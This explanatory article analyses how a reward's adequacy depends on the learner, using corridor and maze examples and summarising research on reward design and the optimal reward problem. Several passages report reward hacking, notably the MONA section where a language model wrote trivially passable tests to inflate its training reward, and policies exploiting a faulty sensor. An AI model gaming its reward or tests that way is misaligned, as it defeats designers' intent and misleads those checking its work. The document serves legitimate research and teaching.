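# How the adequacy of a reward depends on the learner trained on it

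## Rewards, learners and the designer's objective

Reinforcement learning is a family of methods for training a computer program to make a series of decisions. The designer supplies a reward, which is a rule for scoring what happens, and a training algorithm adjusts the program to raise its scores. The program is not shown the right decision for each situation. Researchers developed these methods on games and control problems, and since about 2019 they have also used them on language models. A badly written reward can produce bad behaviour, but a single reward can also produce good behaviour in one program and bad behaviour in another, because the programs differ in algorithm, size, starting point or length of training.

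### Steps, rewards and return

The agent is the program that acts, and its environment is whatever it acts on. At each time step, the agent receives the current state, which describes its situation, and takes an action. The environment then moves to a new state and the agent receives a reward. The agent's policy is the rule that gives the probability of each action in each state.

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses a thermostat as a simple example. The state is the room's temperature, and the actions are turning the heater on or off. The reward is 1 when the temperature is within two degrees of a 70°F target and 0 otherwise. The policy starts close to random, and the temperature swings. Over many runs, trial and error shifts the policy toward heating the room when it is cold and leaving the heater off when it is warm.

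Training aims at the return, which is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards usually counting for less:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the first reward of the run, r₁ the next, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number from 0 to 1. At 1 all rewards count equally, and at 0 only the next one counts. Suppose a maze's shortest way out is 20 steps long, and the only reward is 1 for reaching the exit. With γ at 1, an agent that gets out on step 20 has the same return as one that gets out on step 200, so the return doesn't depend on speed. With γ at 0.99, the faster agent's return is 0.83 and the slower one's is 0.14.

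The discount factor is formally part of the task. In practice, the person running the training tends to choose it with the algorithm's limits in mind, and Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) say in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* that it can equally well be considered one of the algorithm's settings.

### The designer's objective and the training reward

The thermostat's reward differs from what most householders would want, because it is the same at 71.9 degrees as at 68.1, though the warmer room costs more to heat. It therefore helps to distinguish the designer's objective, the training reward and the policy. The designer's objective is what the designer wants, expressed as a score on behaviour, such as comfort minus the heating bill. Papers also call it the true reward, the gold reward or the task metric. The training reward is the one the algorithm uses, and papers often call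 it a proxy when it differs from the objective. The policy is the result of training, and the designer can score it on the objective whichever reward produced it. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2023) defines a policy's score as the average score of the runs it generates. The designer can't observe that average directly but can estimate it by running the policy many times.

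Sometimes the designer can close the gap by using the objective itself as the reward. This is easy in chess, where the designer can score wins. Driving is much harder, as Knox and colleagues explain, because the designer has to combine progress, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear on the car and the effects on everyone outside it into one number. Passengers, regulators and pedestrians might each weigh these factors differently.

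The "reward hypothesis" holds that every goal amounts to maximising an expected sum of rewards. Murphy (2024) remarks in *Reinforcement Learning* that whether this is true depends on what one means by a goal. Even a clear goal can be awkward to score step by step. For example, a single frame of the video game Minecraft may not show whether the player has sheared a sheep to get wool.

### Why training seldom yields the optimal policy

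An environment, a reward and a discount factor determine the best achievable average return, and a policy that achieves it is optimal. Which policies are optimal does not depend on training. The learned policy also depends on the learner, which is everything that turns a reward and an environment into a policy: the algorithm, the neural network, the starting policy, the settings and the training budget. The learned policy can be optimal in a small problem with plenty of training, but in most problems of practical interest it is not.

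Exploration is part of the trouble, because an agent gets information only about the actions it tries. Under epsilon-greedy exploration, a common rule, the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimated value but occasionally, perhaps one time in ten, takes a random one. This can work well when rewards are frequent. But if the only reward requires twenty correct choices in a row, each between two options, random choice reaches it about once in a million attempts, and every other attempt returns zero. Murphy likewise notes that when rewards are sparse, meaning zero for almost every state and action, the reward function may be correct and still be hard to optimise.

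Learners are also limited by the size of their networks. In a small problem, a program can keep a table with a separate entry for every state. Backgammon has about 10²⁰ positions, so a program that plays it needs a network with far fewer adjustable numbers than there are states. Adjusting the network to improve the policy in one state also changes it in others, and the best policy the network can represent may be worse than the optimal one.

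Many methods need a great deal of interaction with the environment to reach a good policy, and training may stop before they do. This is not always bad for the designer. Murphy retells the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an agent rewarded for making paper clips, where the optimal policy might turn the whole world into a paper-clip factory. The disaster happens because the agent optimises its reward very well, whereas a weak learner with the same reward would just make some paper clips.

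### Training methods

**Q-learning** estimates, for each state and action, the return from taking that action and then acting as well as possible. After each step, it moves its estimate toward the reward received plus the discounted estimate for the best action in the next state. The resulting policy takes the action with the highest estimate. Murphy warns that the estimates may diverge when a neural network replaces the table of estimates.

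**Policy-gradient methods** adjust the policy directly. They make an action more probable when it led to a better return than expected, and less probable when it led to a worse one. For many common kinds of policy, they provably converge to a local optimum, a policy that no small change improves, though a very different policy might still be better. Proximal policy optimisation (PPO) is a popular version that removes the incentive to push an action's probability far from its previous value in a single round of updates. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a close relative common in language-model training, compares several outputs for the same prompt, so it doesn't need the extra network that PPO uses to predict returns.

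**Best-of-n sampling** leaves the model unchanged. The model produces n answers to a prompt, the reward scores them all, and the user gets the one with the highest score. A larger n makes the selection stricter.

**Training on a reward model** is the usual approach when no simple rule can score an answer. Developers collect human judgements about which of two answers is better, train a reward model to predict them, and then train the language model on the reward model's scores, often with PPO. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback.

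Lambert lists several ways this last arrangement differs from ordinary reinforcement learning. The agent starts from a pretrained language model rather than a random policy. A whole answer counts as one action and gets one score, usually with no discounting. The reward is itself a trained model and has errors. Developers now also train language models on rewards from programs that check answers, such as whether the solution to a math problem is correct.

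When the learner is a pretrained model, it matters how far training has moved it from its starting point. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average, over outputs sampled from the trained model, of the logarithm of each output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the starting model. The divergence is zero if the two models assign identical probabilities. If the starting model answers yes or no with equal probability and the trained model answers yes nine times in ten, the divergence is about 0.37 (with natural logarithms). Swapping the roles of the two models gives 0.51. The KL divergence is therefore not a true distance, which would be the same in both directions, although practitioners often call it "KL distance".

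Developers commonly subtract a multiple of the KL divergence from the reward during training, to penalise the model for moving away from its starting point. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey with the same main title as Lambert's book, explains that the policy may otherwise drift too far and exploit weaknesses in the reward model without getting any better by human standards. The size of the multiple is another setting of the learner, and tuning it can change the final behaviour considerably. According to Lambert, many developers who train models to reason on checkable rewards drop the penalty.

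### Two ways of judging a reward

One way to judge a reward is by how well it agrees with the designer's objective. Knox and colleagues do this and want an evaluation that does not depend on the choice of algorithm. They propose eight checks. Two examples that need no trained agent are comparing the reward's ranking of two drives with the ranking that people agree on, and comparing the risk tolerance implied by the reward with the risk that people find acceptable.

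Well-known advice from Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto fits this approach. In their standard textbook, they write that the reward should communicate "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved". A chess program, for instance, should be rewarded for winning, not for capturing pieces, because a program rewarded for captures may take pieces and lose the game. Knox and colleagues report that Sutton and Barto would have the designer put knowledge about how to play into the learner's initial policy or initial value estimates instead of the reward.

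Designers often reward more than success, because a reward for success alone can be hard to learn from. Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 publications on reinforcement learning for autonomous driving and found that 13 clearly added rewards for particular ways of driving, such as staying near the centre of the lane or keeping away from other vehicles. This practice is called reward shaping. Some forms provably leave the optimal policies unchanged. Others speed up learning but lower the best performance the learner can reach, and a designer who tracks only the speed of learning may not notice.

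The other way to judge a reward is to train an agent on it and score the resulting policy on the designer's objective. Booth and colleagues compare rewards this way, and designers do so informally whenever they adjust a reward by trial and error. On this view, a reward is adequate if the behaviour it produces is good enough. Even the checks from Knox and colleagues rely partly on trained agents, since one of them involves finding undesirable behaviour in learned policies and checking whether the reward explicitly encourages it.

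Judging a reward by the behaviour it produces can give a different answer from judging it by its agreement with the designer's objective, as the maze shows. The designer wants a quick escape. One candidate reward gives 1 at the exit and nothing elsewhere. Another also gives 1 at the exit, but adds 0.1 for every step that brings the agent closer, with no penalty for moving away. This second reward doesn't match the objective. For an agent with a discount factor of 0.99 and a limit of 200 steps, pacing back and forth until time runs out returns about 4.4, while walking straight out returns about 2.6. The exit-only reward does not have this flaw, and an agent that explores enough to reach the exit can learn the shortest route from that reward.

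If the discount factor is 0, only the next reward counts. With the added rewards, the best action at every step is then to move closer to the exit, and the agent gets out in 20 steps. With the exit-only reward, all actions look equally good until the agent is right next to the exit, so it wanders. The exit-only reward now does worse, even though it matches the objective and the other reward does not. Anyone who judges rewards by the behaviour they produce therefore has to specify which learner is trained on them.

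## What it means for a reward to be adequate for a learner

Researchers who automate reward design already include the learner in their definitions of the design problem. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* (2026) traces the idea to a 2009 paper by Satinder Singh, Richard Lewis and Andrew Barto, who called the designer's objective "fitness" and kept it separate from the training reward. The problem is to find the reward R that maximises the expected value of F(A(R)), where A is a learning procedure that turns R into a policy and F scores that policy. *Reward Design Agent for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Subramanian and colleagues, 2026) gives a very similar definition, in which an algorithm maps an environment and a reward to a policy. *MLREF* (2026) does too, but it also states that the choice of reward "entirely determines the behavior that is learned", which can only be true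 once the environment and the algorithm are fixed.

These definitions ask for the best reward, but a designer often just needs one that is good enough. Write L for the learner, E for the environment and b for the training budget, such as the number of episodes (complete runs of the task). The budget is really part of the learner, but a separate symbol helps because people often lengthen training and change nothing else. Training also involves chance, in the network's starting weights, in exploration and often in the environment. L(R, E, b) is therefore a probability distribution over policies and not a single policy. Programmers fix the random choices of one training run with a number called a seed. If J(π) is the score of policy π on the designer's objective, then:

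R is adequate for (L, b) in E if the average of J(π) over policies π drawn from L(R, E, b) is at least τ.

The bar τ (tau) is for the designer to set.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* gives an example of how much results can vary between rewards when the learner and training budget stay the same. Eureka, a system in which a language model writes reward code, produced eight rewards for a simulated robot that has to press a button. It then trained a PPO policy on each reward for one million steps. The policies' success rates ranged from 0% to 89%. The 0% result shows only how that reward does with PPO and a million steps, not how it would do with ten million steps or another algorithm.

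### A corridor with a distant payoff

Suppose an agent can stay where it starts and work, which earns 1 per step under both the training reward and the designer's objective. It can also walk to the far end of a corridor, which takes five moves that earn nothing. A faulty sensor there registers three units of work for every step the agent stands at that end, so it earns 3 per step under the training reward and 0 under the designer's objective.

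The simplest learner to analyse is a planner that knows the environment and compares plans by adding up the next d rewards. Working earns 1 per step, or d in total. Walking to the far end earns nothing for five steps and 3 for each step after that, or 3(d − 5) in total. When d is 7, working earns 7 and walking earns 6, so the agent works, and it keeps working because it faces the same comparison at every step. When d is 8, working earns 8 and walking earns 9, so the agent leaves for good. Looking one step further ahead therefore lowers the designer's long-run score from 1 per step to 0. If an adequate reward must lead to a score of at least 0.8 per step, this one is adequate only for planners with d of 7 or less.

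A planner with no cut-off and a discount factor γ has a similar threshold. Working forever returns 1/(1 − γ), and walking to the sensor returns 3γ⁵/(1 − γ). Walking returns more when 3γ⁵ exceeds 1, which requires a γ above about 0.803. *Effective Reward Specification in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives a rule of thumb that an agent with discount factor γ looks ahead roughly 1/(1 − γ) steps, which is about five steps here. A planner that stopped counting rewards after five steps would never leave, but the discounted planner does, because a third of the total weight lies beyond the fifth step, where the rewards are three times as large.

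Many learners don't know the environment in advance and have to come across the sensor by accident. Suppose a learner gets one try at the corridor per episode and makes each of the five moves with probability 0.1. It reaches the sensor once in 100,000 episodes on average. The chance of at least one visit in n episodes is 1 − (1 − 0.00001)ⁿ, which is 9.5% for 10,000 episodes and 63% for 100,000. These percentages are upper limits on the chance that training ends in exploitation, because one visit may not change the policy. Basic Q-learning carries information about a reward back by only one state per visit, so it needs several visits before the reward raises the estimated value of entering the corridor. Even with a discount factor of 0.99, which makes exploitation the optimal policy, this learner may spend all its training working.

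### Averages, unlucky runs and rankings

Assume for simplicity that one visit to the sensor is enough. A training run that finds the sensor ends with a policy that scores 0, and any other run ends with a policy that scores 1. With a budget of 10,000 episodes, the average score is about 0.90, so the reward is adequate if the threshold is 0.8. With 100,000 episodes, the average is 0.37 and the reward is inadequate.

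A designer might instead require that at least 99% of runs produce a policy that scores 0.8 or more. The reward fails this standard even at 10,000 episodes, because nearly one run in ten ends with no work done. An average is a reasonable standard for a designer who can train several policies, test them and discard the bad ones, but the share of runs that go wrong matters more for one who will train once and use the resulting policy.

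Measuring that share takes many runs. Lee and colleagues used three seeds per task. Booth and colleagues usually trained ten agents per reward, then ran 1,000 more trials for the Q-learning cases where a change of settings made the most difference. If 9.5% of runs go wrong, three runs will all look fine 74% of the time, and ten will all look fine 37% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing at least one failure requires 30 runs.

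The bar can also be relative to other rewards. Booth and colleagues suggest counting a reward as effective for a learner if it is in the top quarter of the rewards they tested with that learner, and as ineffective if it is in the bottom quarter. This suits their purpose of comparing learners, since some learners may score higher with almost any reward. But a quarter of the rewards will pass even if all of them produce terrible behaviour, and a reward can drop out of the top quarter when better ones are added, even though it still produces the same behaviour. Definitions that require the best reward in a set have the same weakness, because every reward in the set may be bad. Anyone deciding whether to use a policy therefore needs an absolute bar.

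The score also has to measure what the designer wants, which a benchmark's score may not do. Lee and colleagues describe a simulated humanoid that should push a package gently to a target. One of Eureka's rewards produced a policy that threw the package there, and the benchmark counted this as a success. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* reports something similar for walking and crawling. Of 67 learned policies, nine earned more than 75% of the benchmark's reward, but the raters, two of the paper's authors, judged all nine unnatural. Those policies meet a threshold on the benchmark score but would probably miss one on the designer's objective.

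### Exploitation and weak signals

In a modified version of the task, work earns no reward, and the far end of the corridor holds something the designer wants, worth 3 per step in both the training reward and the objective. The training reward is faithful because it equals the objective. But a planner at the start with d of 5 or less computes a total of zero for every path it considers.

| Steps the planner looks ahead | Faulty sensor at the far end | Real value at the far end |
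|---|---|---|
| 1 to 5 | Works | Every action ties at the start |
| 6 or 7 | Works | Walks to the far end |
| 8 or more | Exploits the sensor | Walks to the far end |

More foresight makes the faithful reward adequate and the unfaithful one inadequate.

A planner that breaks ties at random may still get close enough to the far end by luck. It needs only one move in the right direction when d is 5, but five when d is 1. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, built a small world with this problem. A simulated bird looks for worms in three dead-end corridors, and the designer counts the worms it eats. From some positions, a worm affects the bird's choice only if the bird plans at least eight steps ahead. A bird with a shorter planning depth moves at random from there. With a depth of 8 or more, the designer's count was the best possible reward.

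The learner that explores at random has the same odds of reaching the far end as it did with the faulty sensor. Poor exploration protected the designer in that case, but now the designer wants the learner to get there. In 10,000 episodes, it has a 9.5% chance of reaching the far end even once, and it needs about 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance.

*A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* describes the two failures as opposite extremes. The reward is either easy to optimise but poorly aligned with what the designer wants, or well aligned but too sparse to learn from. Both produce a bad policy, so the score on the objective can't distinguish exploitation from a weak signal. The training reward usually can, because an exploiting agent collects a lot of it (3 per step at the faulty sensor, against 1 for the intended work), while an agent with a weak signal collects little or none. The diagnosis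 matters because more exploration or longer training may help a learner that has had too little signal, but can make exploitation more likely.

A signal can also be weak without being sparse, and the weakness can hurt one algorithm much more than another. *Machine Intelligence on the Edge* (2025) trained agents to locate patterns in heart signals and judged them by the F-1 score, a measure of accuracy that falls with both false alarms and misses. One experiment also used the F-1 score as the reward and compared it with a simpler reward of 10 points for each correct detection, minus 5 for each false alarm or miss. With PPO, training on the F-1 score was slower and less stable but ended up about as well. With soft actor-critic (SAC), another common algorithm, it reached an F-1 score of only about 0.6, more than 0.35 below the result with the simpler reward. The researchers' explanation is that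 the F-1 score doesn't clearly separate the effects of the two kinds of error.

### Search range and optimisation pressure

A learner's search range is the set of policies it can find in practice, given its network, exploration and foresight. Optimisation pressure is how strongly training favours high-reward behaviour over the behaviour the learner started with. Increasing one can have quite different consequences for the designer from increasing the other, though people may call the learner stronger in both cases.

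*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) defines pressure without changing the range. In one of the paper's methods, the agent takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(Q/α), where Q is the best return available after that action. A large α makes the choice almost random. As α approaches zero, the agent nearly always takes the action with the highest Q, so a small α means high pressure.

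The same formula works for the corridor with the faulty sensor if the planner's sums replace Q. When d is 7, the sum for working is 1 higher than the sum for leaving. The probability of working at the start is 52% when α is 10, 73% when α is 1, and over 99.9% when α is 0.1, so more pressure makes this planner more reliable. When d is 8, the sum for leaving is 1 higher, and the same percentages are the probabilities of leaving. Whether more pressure raises or lowers the designer's score therefore depends on whether exploitation is within the planner's range.

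In real training, range and pressure often change together. A longer run gives the algorithm more time to reinforce whatever scores well, and more time to reach the sensor through exploration. If an experiment finds that more training made behaviour worse, further measurements are needed to tell whether range or pressure was responsible.

Designers can also deliberately limit how far ahead a learner looks for reward. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) trains agents to maximise only the reward for the next action, which is the same as using a discount factor of 0. If the agent needs to plan ahead, the reward includes an overseer's judgement of how useful each action will be later. In one experiment, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. With ordinary reinforcement learning, it learned to write tests that all had the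 same correct answer, which made the coding trivial. It earned a high training reward but scored low on separate, high-quality tests. The model trained with MONA earned less training reward but did much better on the separate tests.

The method works only against exploitation that takes several steps, such as walking down the corridor to the sensor. It can't stop a model from telling users what they want to hear, because that takes only one answer. Farquhar and colleagues also warn that the method may reduce performance, since the agent won't learn good strategies that the overseer doesn't understand.

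### What belongs to the learner

The learner includes the algorithm, the network and the starting policy, but also the rule for choosing which policy to keep, which is easier to overlook. Most reward-design methods keep the policy from the end of training, but a researcher can instead keep the one from the point in training where its own reward peaked. *A Bird's-Eye View of Iterative Reward Design* tested 30 changes to reward-design methods, and this was one of only four that clearly helped. A reward could therefore be adequate under one rule but not the other. For the starting policy, Lee and colleagues sometimes use the best policy that an earlier reward produced. A new reward that does well this way has worked for a learner that already had some of the skill, and it might do worse for one trained from scratch.

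Booth and colleagues also include the environment, and call the combination a "learning context". If we keep the environment separate, we can say that a reward is adequate for a learner in one maze and inadequate for the same learner in another.

The discount factor is harder to classify because it is formally part of the task, but people often choose it to suit the algorithm. One reason, according to *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025), is that lowering it often makes neural network training more stable, even if the objective has no discounting. *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) likewise found that larger discount factors helped agents plan over long horizons but made learning less stable.

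*The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) deals with this by using two discount factors. The evaluation discount factor is part of the problem, and the person running the training can't change it. The guidance discount factor is a setting of the planner and can be lower.

They also prove that the guidance factor controls something very like search range, namely the set of policies that could be optimal under some environment dynamics when the states, actions and rewards are fixed. At a factor of 0, the set contains only one policy (barring ties), which takes the highest immediate reward in every state. Raising the factor never removes a policy from the set. Close to 1, the set contains at least |A|^(|S|−2) of the |A|^|S| possible policies, where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states, provided that the best available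 reward differs between states. With 10 states and 2 actions, that is at least 256 out of 1,024.

A smaller range can help even when the reward is faithful. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random problems of this size with an evaluation factor of 0.99 and let the planner estimate each environment from a limited number of sample runs. On average, the best guidance factor was well below 0.99, and it rose as the planner got more data. With little data, a far-sighted planner fits its plans to errors in the estimate.

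van Seijen, Fatemi and Tavakoli (2019), in *Using a Logarithmic Mapping to Enable Lower Discount Factors in Reinforcement Learning*, also separate the score that matters from the one the agent optimises. In their examples, the score that matters is the undiscounted reward over 12 steps. A high discount factor does better on a task where the agent has to accept a small penalty to get a large reward later. A low one does better on a task with a large, distant object and a small, nearby one. The far-sighted agent goes for the large object first and runs out of time, while the short-sighted agent collects both.

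The right discount factor can also depend on how the agent stores its estimates. Van Seijen and colleagues tested this on a row of 50 states where always going left is optimal at every discount factor. An agent with a separate table entry for each state performed well with every discount factor. Agents whose estimates grouped neighbouring states together failed when the discount factor was too low, and the wider the groups, the higher it had to be. The same reward, with the same optimal policy, was therefore a weak signal for some agents but not for others.

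Some practical evidence suggests that the discount factor also affects exploitation. In tractography, the reconstruction of nerve pathways from brain scans, agents may go round in loops to collect more reward, according to *What Matters in Reinforcement Learning for Tractography* (2023). Most of the agents in the paper's experiments did best with discount factors between 0.5 and 0.85, which is low by the field's standards. The paper suggests that a low factor may deter looping, but does not test this separately. In small random environments, Karwowski and colleagues found only a weak correlation, about 0.07, between the discount factor and how much of the designer's objective the agent lost under heavy optimisation. However, they applied the same discount factor to the training reward and the objective, so changing it changed the task as well as the learner.

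The discount factor could also be counted as part of the reward. *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) lists reward shaping and tuning the training discount factor as the main ways of training on something other than the actual objective. Sorg and colleagues treat the rule for adding up rewards as part of the agent's goals, but count planning depth among its other parameters. That division looks arbitrary in the corridor with the faulty sensor, where cutting the planning depth d from 8 to 7 stops the agent from leaving, and so does cutting the discount factor γ from 0.9 to 0.7. It would be odd to say that the first change made the agent a weaker learner while the second gave it a different goal.

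Jiang and colleagues avoid this problem by using two discount factors. The designer's factor is part of the objective, and the training factor is part of the learner. Booth and colleagues found that rankings of rewards barely carry over from one training factor to another, which is another reason to treat the training factor as a setting of the learner.

This choice affects which rewards count as faithful. In the corridor, the policy with the highest return at a discount factor of 0.7 is to work, as the designer wants, but at 0.9 it is to exploit the sensor. Whether the reward is faithful depends on the designer's discount factor. If the designer cares about the long run, the reward is unfaithful, and an agent trained with a factor of 0.7 behaves well only because it is short-sighted.

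## Why a limited learner can need a reward other than the designer's

A designer who has to work with a short-sighted or forgetful learner can still change its training reward. Choosing the best reward for that learner is the reward-design problem from the 2009 paper mentioned earlier, now known as the optimal reward problem. *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, by Singh, Lewis and colleagues, develops it further.

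### The optimal reward problem

Let G(R, θ) be an agent with training reward R and settings θ (theta), which cover everything else about it, such as its learning rate, exploration rate and planning depth. In environment E, the agent produces a history h, the full record of what it observes and does over its lifetime. If J(h) is the designer's score for that history, then:

R*(θ) = the R in 𝓡 with the highest average J(h), where h comes from running G(R, θ) in E

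The set 𝓡 contains the rewards the designer is willing to consider. The formula includes the agent's settings, θ, so changing them can change which reward is best. The score covers the agent's whole lifetime, including mistakes during learning, so a reward that only speeds up learning can still score highest. If 𝓡 includes the designer's objective, the best reward in the set scores at least as well as that objective would.

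Sorg (2011) points out in *The Optimal Reward Problem* that one reward ordinarily serves two purposes. It states the designer's preferences, by which the agent is judged, and it guides the agent's behaviour. The best reward for the first purpose need not be the best for the second. Singh and colleagues compare this with evolution, where the "objective" is reproductive success but animals find food, sex and play rewarding. Sorg borrows a related example from the economists Samuelson and Swinkels. Many people fear even a snake they know is harmless. People are not very good at telling snakes apart, and learning the difference by experience can be fatal.

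In Sorg's example, a Q-learning agent lives in a 6 × 6 grid with unlimited worms in one corner and unlimited fish in another. The designer's objective gives 0.04 for eating a worm and 1 for eating a fish, but the agent can get a fish only by carrying a worm across the grid without eating it. Sorg searched for the best reward separately for each lifetime length, from 1,000 to 50,000 steps. The baseline was the designer's reward plus whatever constant worked best.

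The best reward led the agent to eat worms in lifetimes of up to 25,000 steps, and to fish in lifetimes of 26,000 steps or more. With the designer's reward, the agent didn't switch to fishing until lifetimes reached about 40,000 steps. For lifetimes between 12,000 and 25,000 steps, the best reward reversed the designer's preferences by rewarding worms highly and penalizing fish heavily. An agent can learn to fish in that time, but has too little time left to benefit. More random exploration delayed the switch to fishing, because a random action can make the agent eat the worm on the way. So the best reward depended on both the training budget and the exploration rate.

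### Six kinds of agent

Sorg and colleagues classify agents by their training reward and their settings:

| Training reward | Designer's usual settings | Best affordable settings | Best settings without limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Designer's objective | Conventional agent | θ-optimal agent | θ-unbounded agent |
| Best reward available | F-optimal agent | Boundedly optimal agent | Unbounded agent |

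The F in "F-optimal" stands for the agent's return. An agent in this table does at least as well as any agent to its left in the same row or above it in the same column, because the designer had more options.

The paper's main claim is that in many environments, the boundedly optimal agent does strictly better than the θ-optimal one. If so, a better reward would recover some of the performance lost to the agent's limits. Testing this directly would require finding the best settings within those limits, which is usually intractable. The experiments instead compare the conventional agent with an approximation of the F-optimal agent, which has the same settings but a different reward. This comparison can show that a new reward helps, but usually not whether better settings would have helped as much.

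### Limited foresight

The first experiment uses the foraging world described earlier, where a bird needs to plan up to eight steps ahead to take account of every worm. The training reward combines the designer's count of worms with a bonus for variety:

R = β₁ × (1 if the bird has just eaten, otherwise 0) + β₂ × (1 − 1/c)

Here c is the number of steps since the bird last took this action in this state. Repeating an action from two steps ago earns a bonus of 0.5β₂, while repeating one from 100 steps ago earns 0.99β₂. With this bonus, a bird that can't plan all the way to the worm searches the corridors systematically instead of wandering at random.

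For each planning depth from 0 to 9, Sorg and colleagues searched for the best weights β₁ and β₂ using runs of 10,000 steps. They compared the resulting reward with the designer's in 200 trials of 200,000 steps. The new reward helped a great deal at intermediate depths but made no difference at depth 0 or from depth 8 up. In some cases, it helped as much as planning two steps further ahead.

No reward could affect the depth-0 agent because the researchers defined it to assign every action a value of zero and move at random. In *Reward Design via Online Gradient Ascent*, Sorg, Singh and Lewis instead defined a depth-0 agent as one that chooses actions by their immediate reward. In a similar foraging world, a flexible enough reward brought even this agent close to the best possible score. But changing the reward still brought no benefit at depth 6, which in that version let the agent plan far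 enough ahead to reach any worm.

### Faulty models of the environment

In the second experiment, the bird could plan without a depth limit, but it sensed only its location, whether it was hungry and whether it was standing on the worm. It treated these observations as a complete description of the situation, although the places it had already searched also mattered. Its model therefore predicted worms wherever it had found them before, even in a place it had just checked.

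| Agent | Worms per step | Worms in 200,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Designer's reward | 0.0000086 | about 2 |
| Random actions | 0.0060 | about 1,200 |
| Best reward found | 0.0745 | about 14,900 |
| Unbounded agent, which keeps track of where it has looked | 0.1153 | about 23,100 |

With the designer's reward, the bird kept searching the same place and did far worse than an agent acting at random. The best reward weighted eating at 0.147 and variety at 0.989, which got the bird moving again. Singh and colleagues report the same ranking for shorter lifetimes of 10,000 steps, with averages of 1.1 worms for the designer's reward, 60.5 for random actions and 408.7 for the best reward.

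They also explain why reward shaping that leaves optimal policies unchanged would not be enough here. Its influence fades as the agent learns. That is fine for an agent that will eventually find a good policy by itself, but this bird needs a lasting reason to explore.

The third experiment has a dark room in the middle of the grid. The room covers two locations that the agent's sensor can't tell apart, and each new worm appears in the opposite corner from the last one. With the designer's reward, the agent kept entering and leaving the room on the same side, because its model predicted that it would sometimes come out on the other. It ate 0.0138 worms per step. The best reward included a large penalty for being in places where the agent's recent predictions had been wrong, so the agent took the long way round and ate 0.0895 worms per step. The best agent that avoids the room eats 0.0903.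 An agent that could keep track of its position in the dark would probably walk through the room and eat more.

Sorg and colleagues then put the same agent in a world where a giant fan usually blows it away from the worm. There the agent got 0.0335 worms per step with the designer's reward, 0.0806 with the best reward, and 0.0782 with the reward tuned for the dark room. The dark-room reward therefore worked almost as well as the best one in the new environment. However, the learner was the same in both environments, and in both the longer route avoided the part where its model was wrong.

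The last experiment uses Acrobot, a standard task in which a two-link arm has to swing its tip above a line. The designer wants the arm to do this in as few steps as possible over 50 episodes. The learner is a Q-learning agent that divides each joint angle and speed into bins. With more bins, the agent can distinguish more situations but shares less experience between them.

In this task, the best reward hardly changed with the learner's resolution. It was always about −0.1 + h, where h is the height of the tip, from −1 to 1. It beat the designer's reward at every resolution except the coarsest, with two bins, where the agent's estimates were too crude to use the height. At many resolutions, improving the reward could help more than increasing the resolution.

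### Would an unlimited agent benefit?

Sorg and colleagues conjecture that an agent without limits gains nothing from a specially designed reward. They write this as an equality between the boundedly optimal agent and the unbounded one, which looks like a slip. Their reason is that an unbounded agent can maximise the designer's objective directly, which supports an equality between the two agents in the right-hand column of the table, the θ-unbounded agent and the unbounded agent. Sorg states this second equality as a fact in the 2011 thesis.

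In this form, the claim is true almost by definition. The settings "without limits" allow every possible rule for choosing actions from past observations, including the one that does best on the designer's objective, and no reward can produce a better one.

The paper also makes a more informative claim, that new rewards help less when the designer has more agents to choose from. The foraging results only partly support this. The benefit first rose with planning depth and then fell. The bird that couldn't see distant worms benefited enormously even with unlimited planning depth, so removing one limit can leave another that matters just as much.

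Searching for a better reward also takes computing time that the agent could spend planning. Bratman, Singh and colleagues (*Strong Mitigation*, 2012) compared agents that used some of their time to learn a reward with agents that used all of it to plan with the designer's reward. In a small foraging world, learning a reward was better if the agent had less than about 0.22 milliseconds per decision. With more time, planning with the designer's reward was better, and at a planning depth of 11 doing so was optimal.

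In a larger foraging world, where the agents also had to learn how the environment worked, the reward-learning agents did better at every time limit tested, partly because their rewards made them explore more persistently. They also did better for the same computing time in the board game Othello, which has roughly 10²⁸ positions. In a large task, the designer's reward may therefore become good enough only with much more computing time than the designer has.

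### Keeping the reward and changing the agent

In the planning-depth experiment, Sorg and colleagues searched for a new reward at each depth, and the designer's count of worms was always one of the candidates. Apart from errors in the search, the chosen reward therefore could not do worse than the count at any depth. The experiment did not test whether a reward tuned for depth 3 might do worse than the count at depth 8. A developer who keeps the same reward when moving to a stronger system faces that possibility.

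The rewards themselves suggest that the answer could vary:

- **The variety bonus** does not fade as the agent improves. With the weights from the second experiment, repeating an action from two steps ago instead of a long-neglected one costs about 0.49, more than three times the reward for eating a worm. A bird that could see the worm might therefore take a roundabout route to it.
- **The dark-room penalty** depends on the agent's own prediction errors. An agent that could model the room correctly would incur little penalty there and could take the shorter route.
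- **The Acrobot reward** is positive whenever the tip is above 0.1, while the target line is at 0.5 and crossing it ends the episode. An agent that could keep the tip between those heights would earn more by never finishing. The arm's weak motor may make this impossible.

A reward can also determine the agent's behaviour completely. Sorg's example gives 0 for the action a chosen policy would take and −1 for every other action. Any planner that looks at least one step ahead will follow that policy, however bad its model of the environment is. A stronger planner would neither exploit this reward nor improve on the policy.

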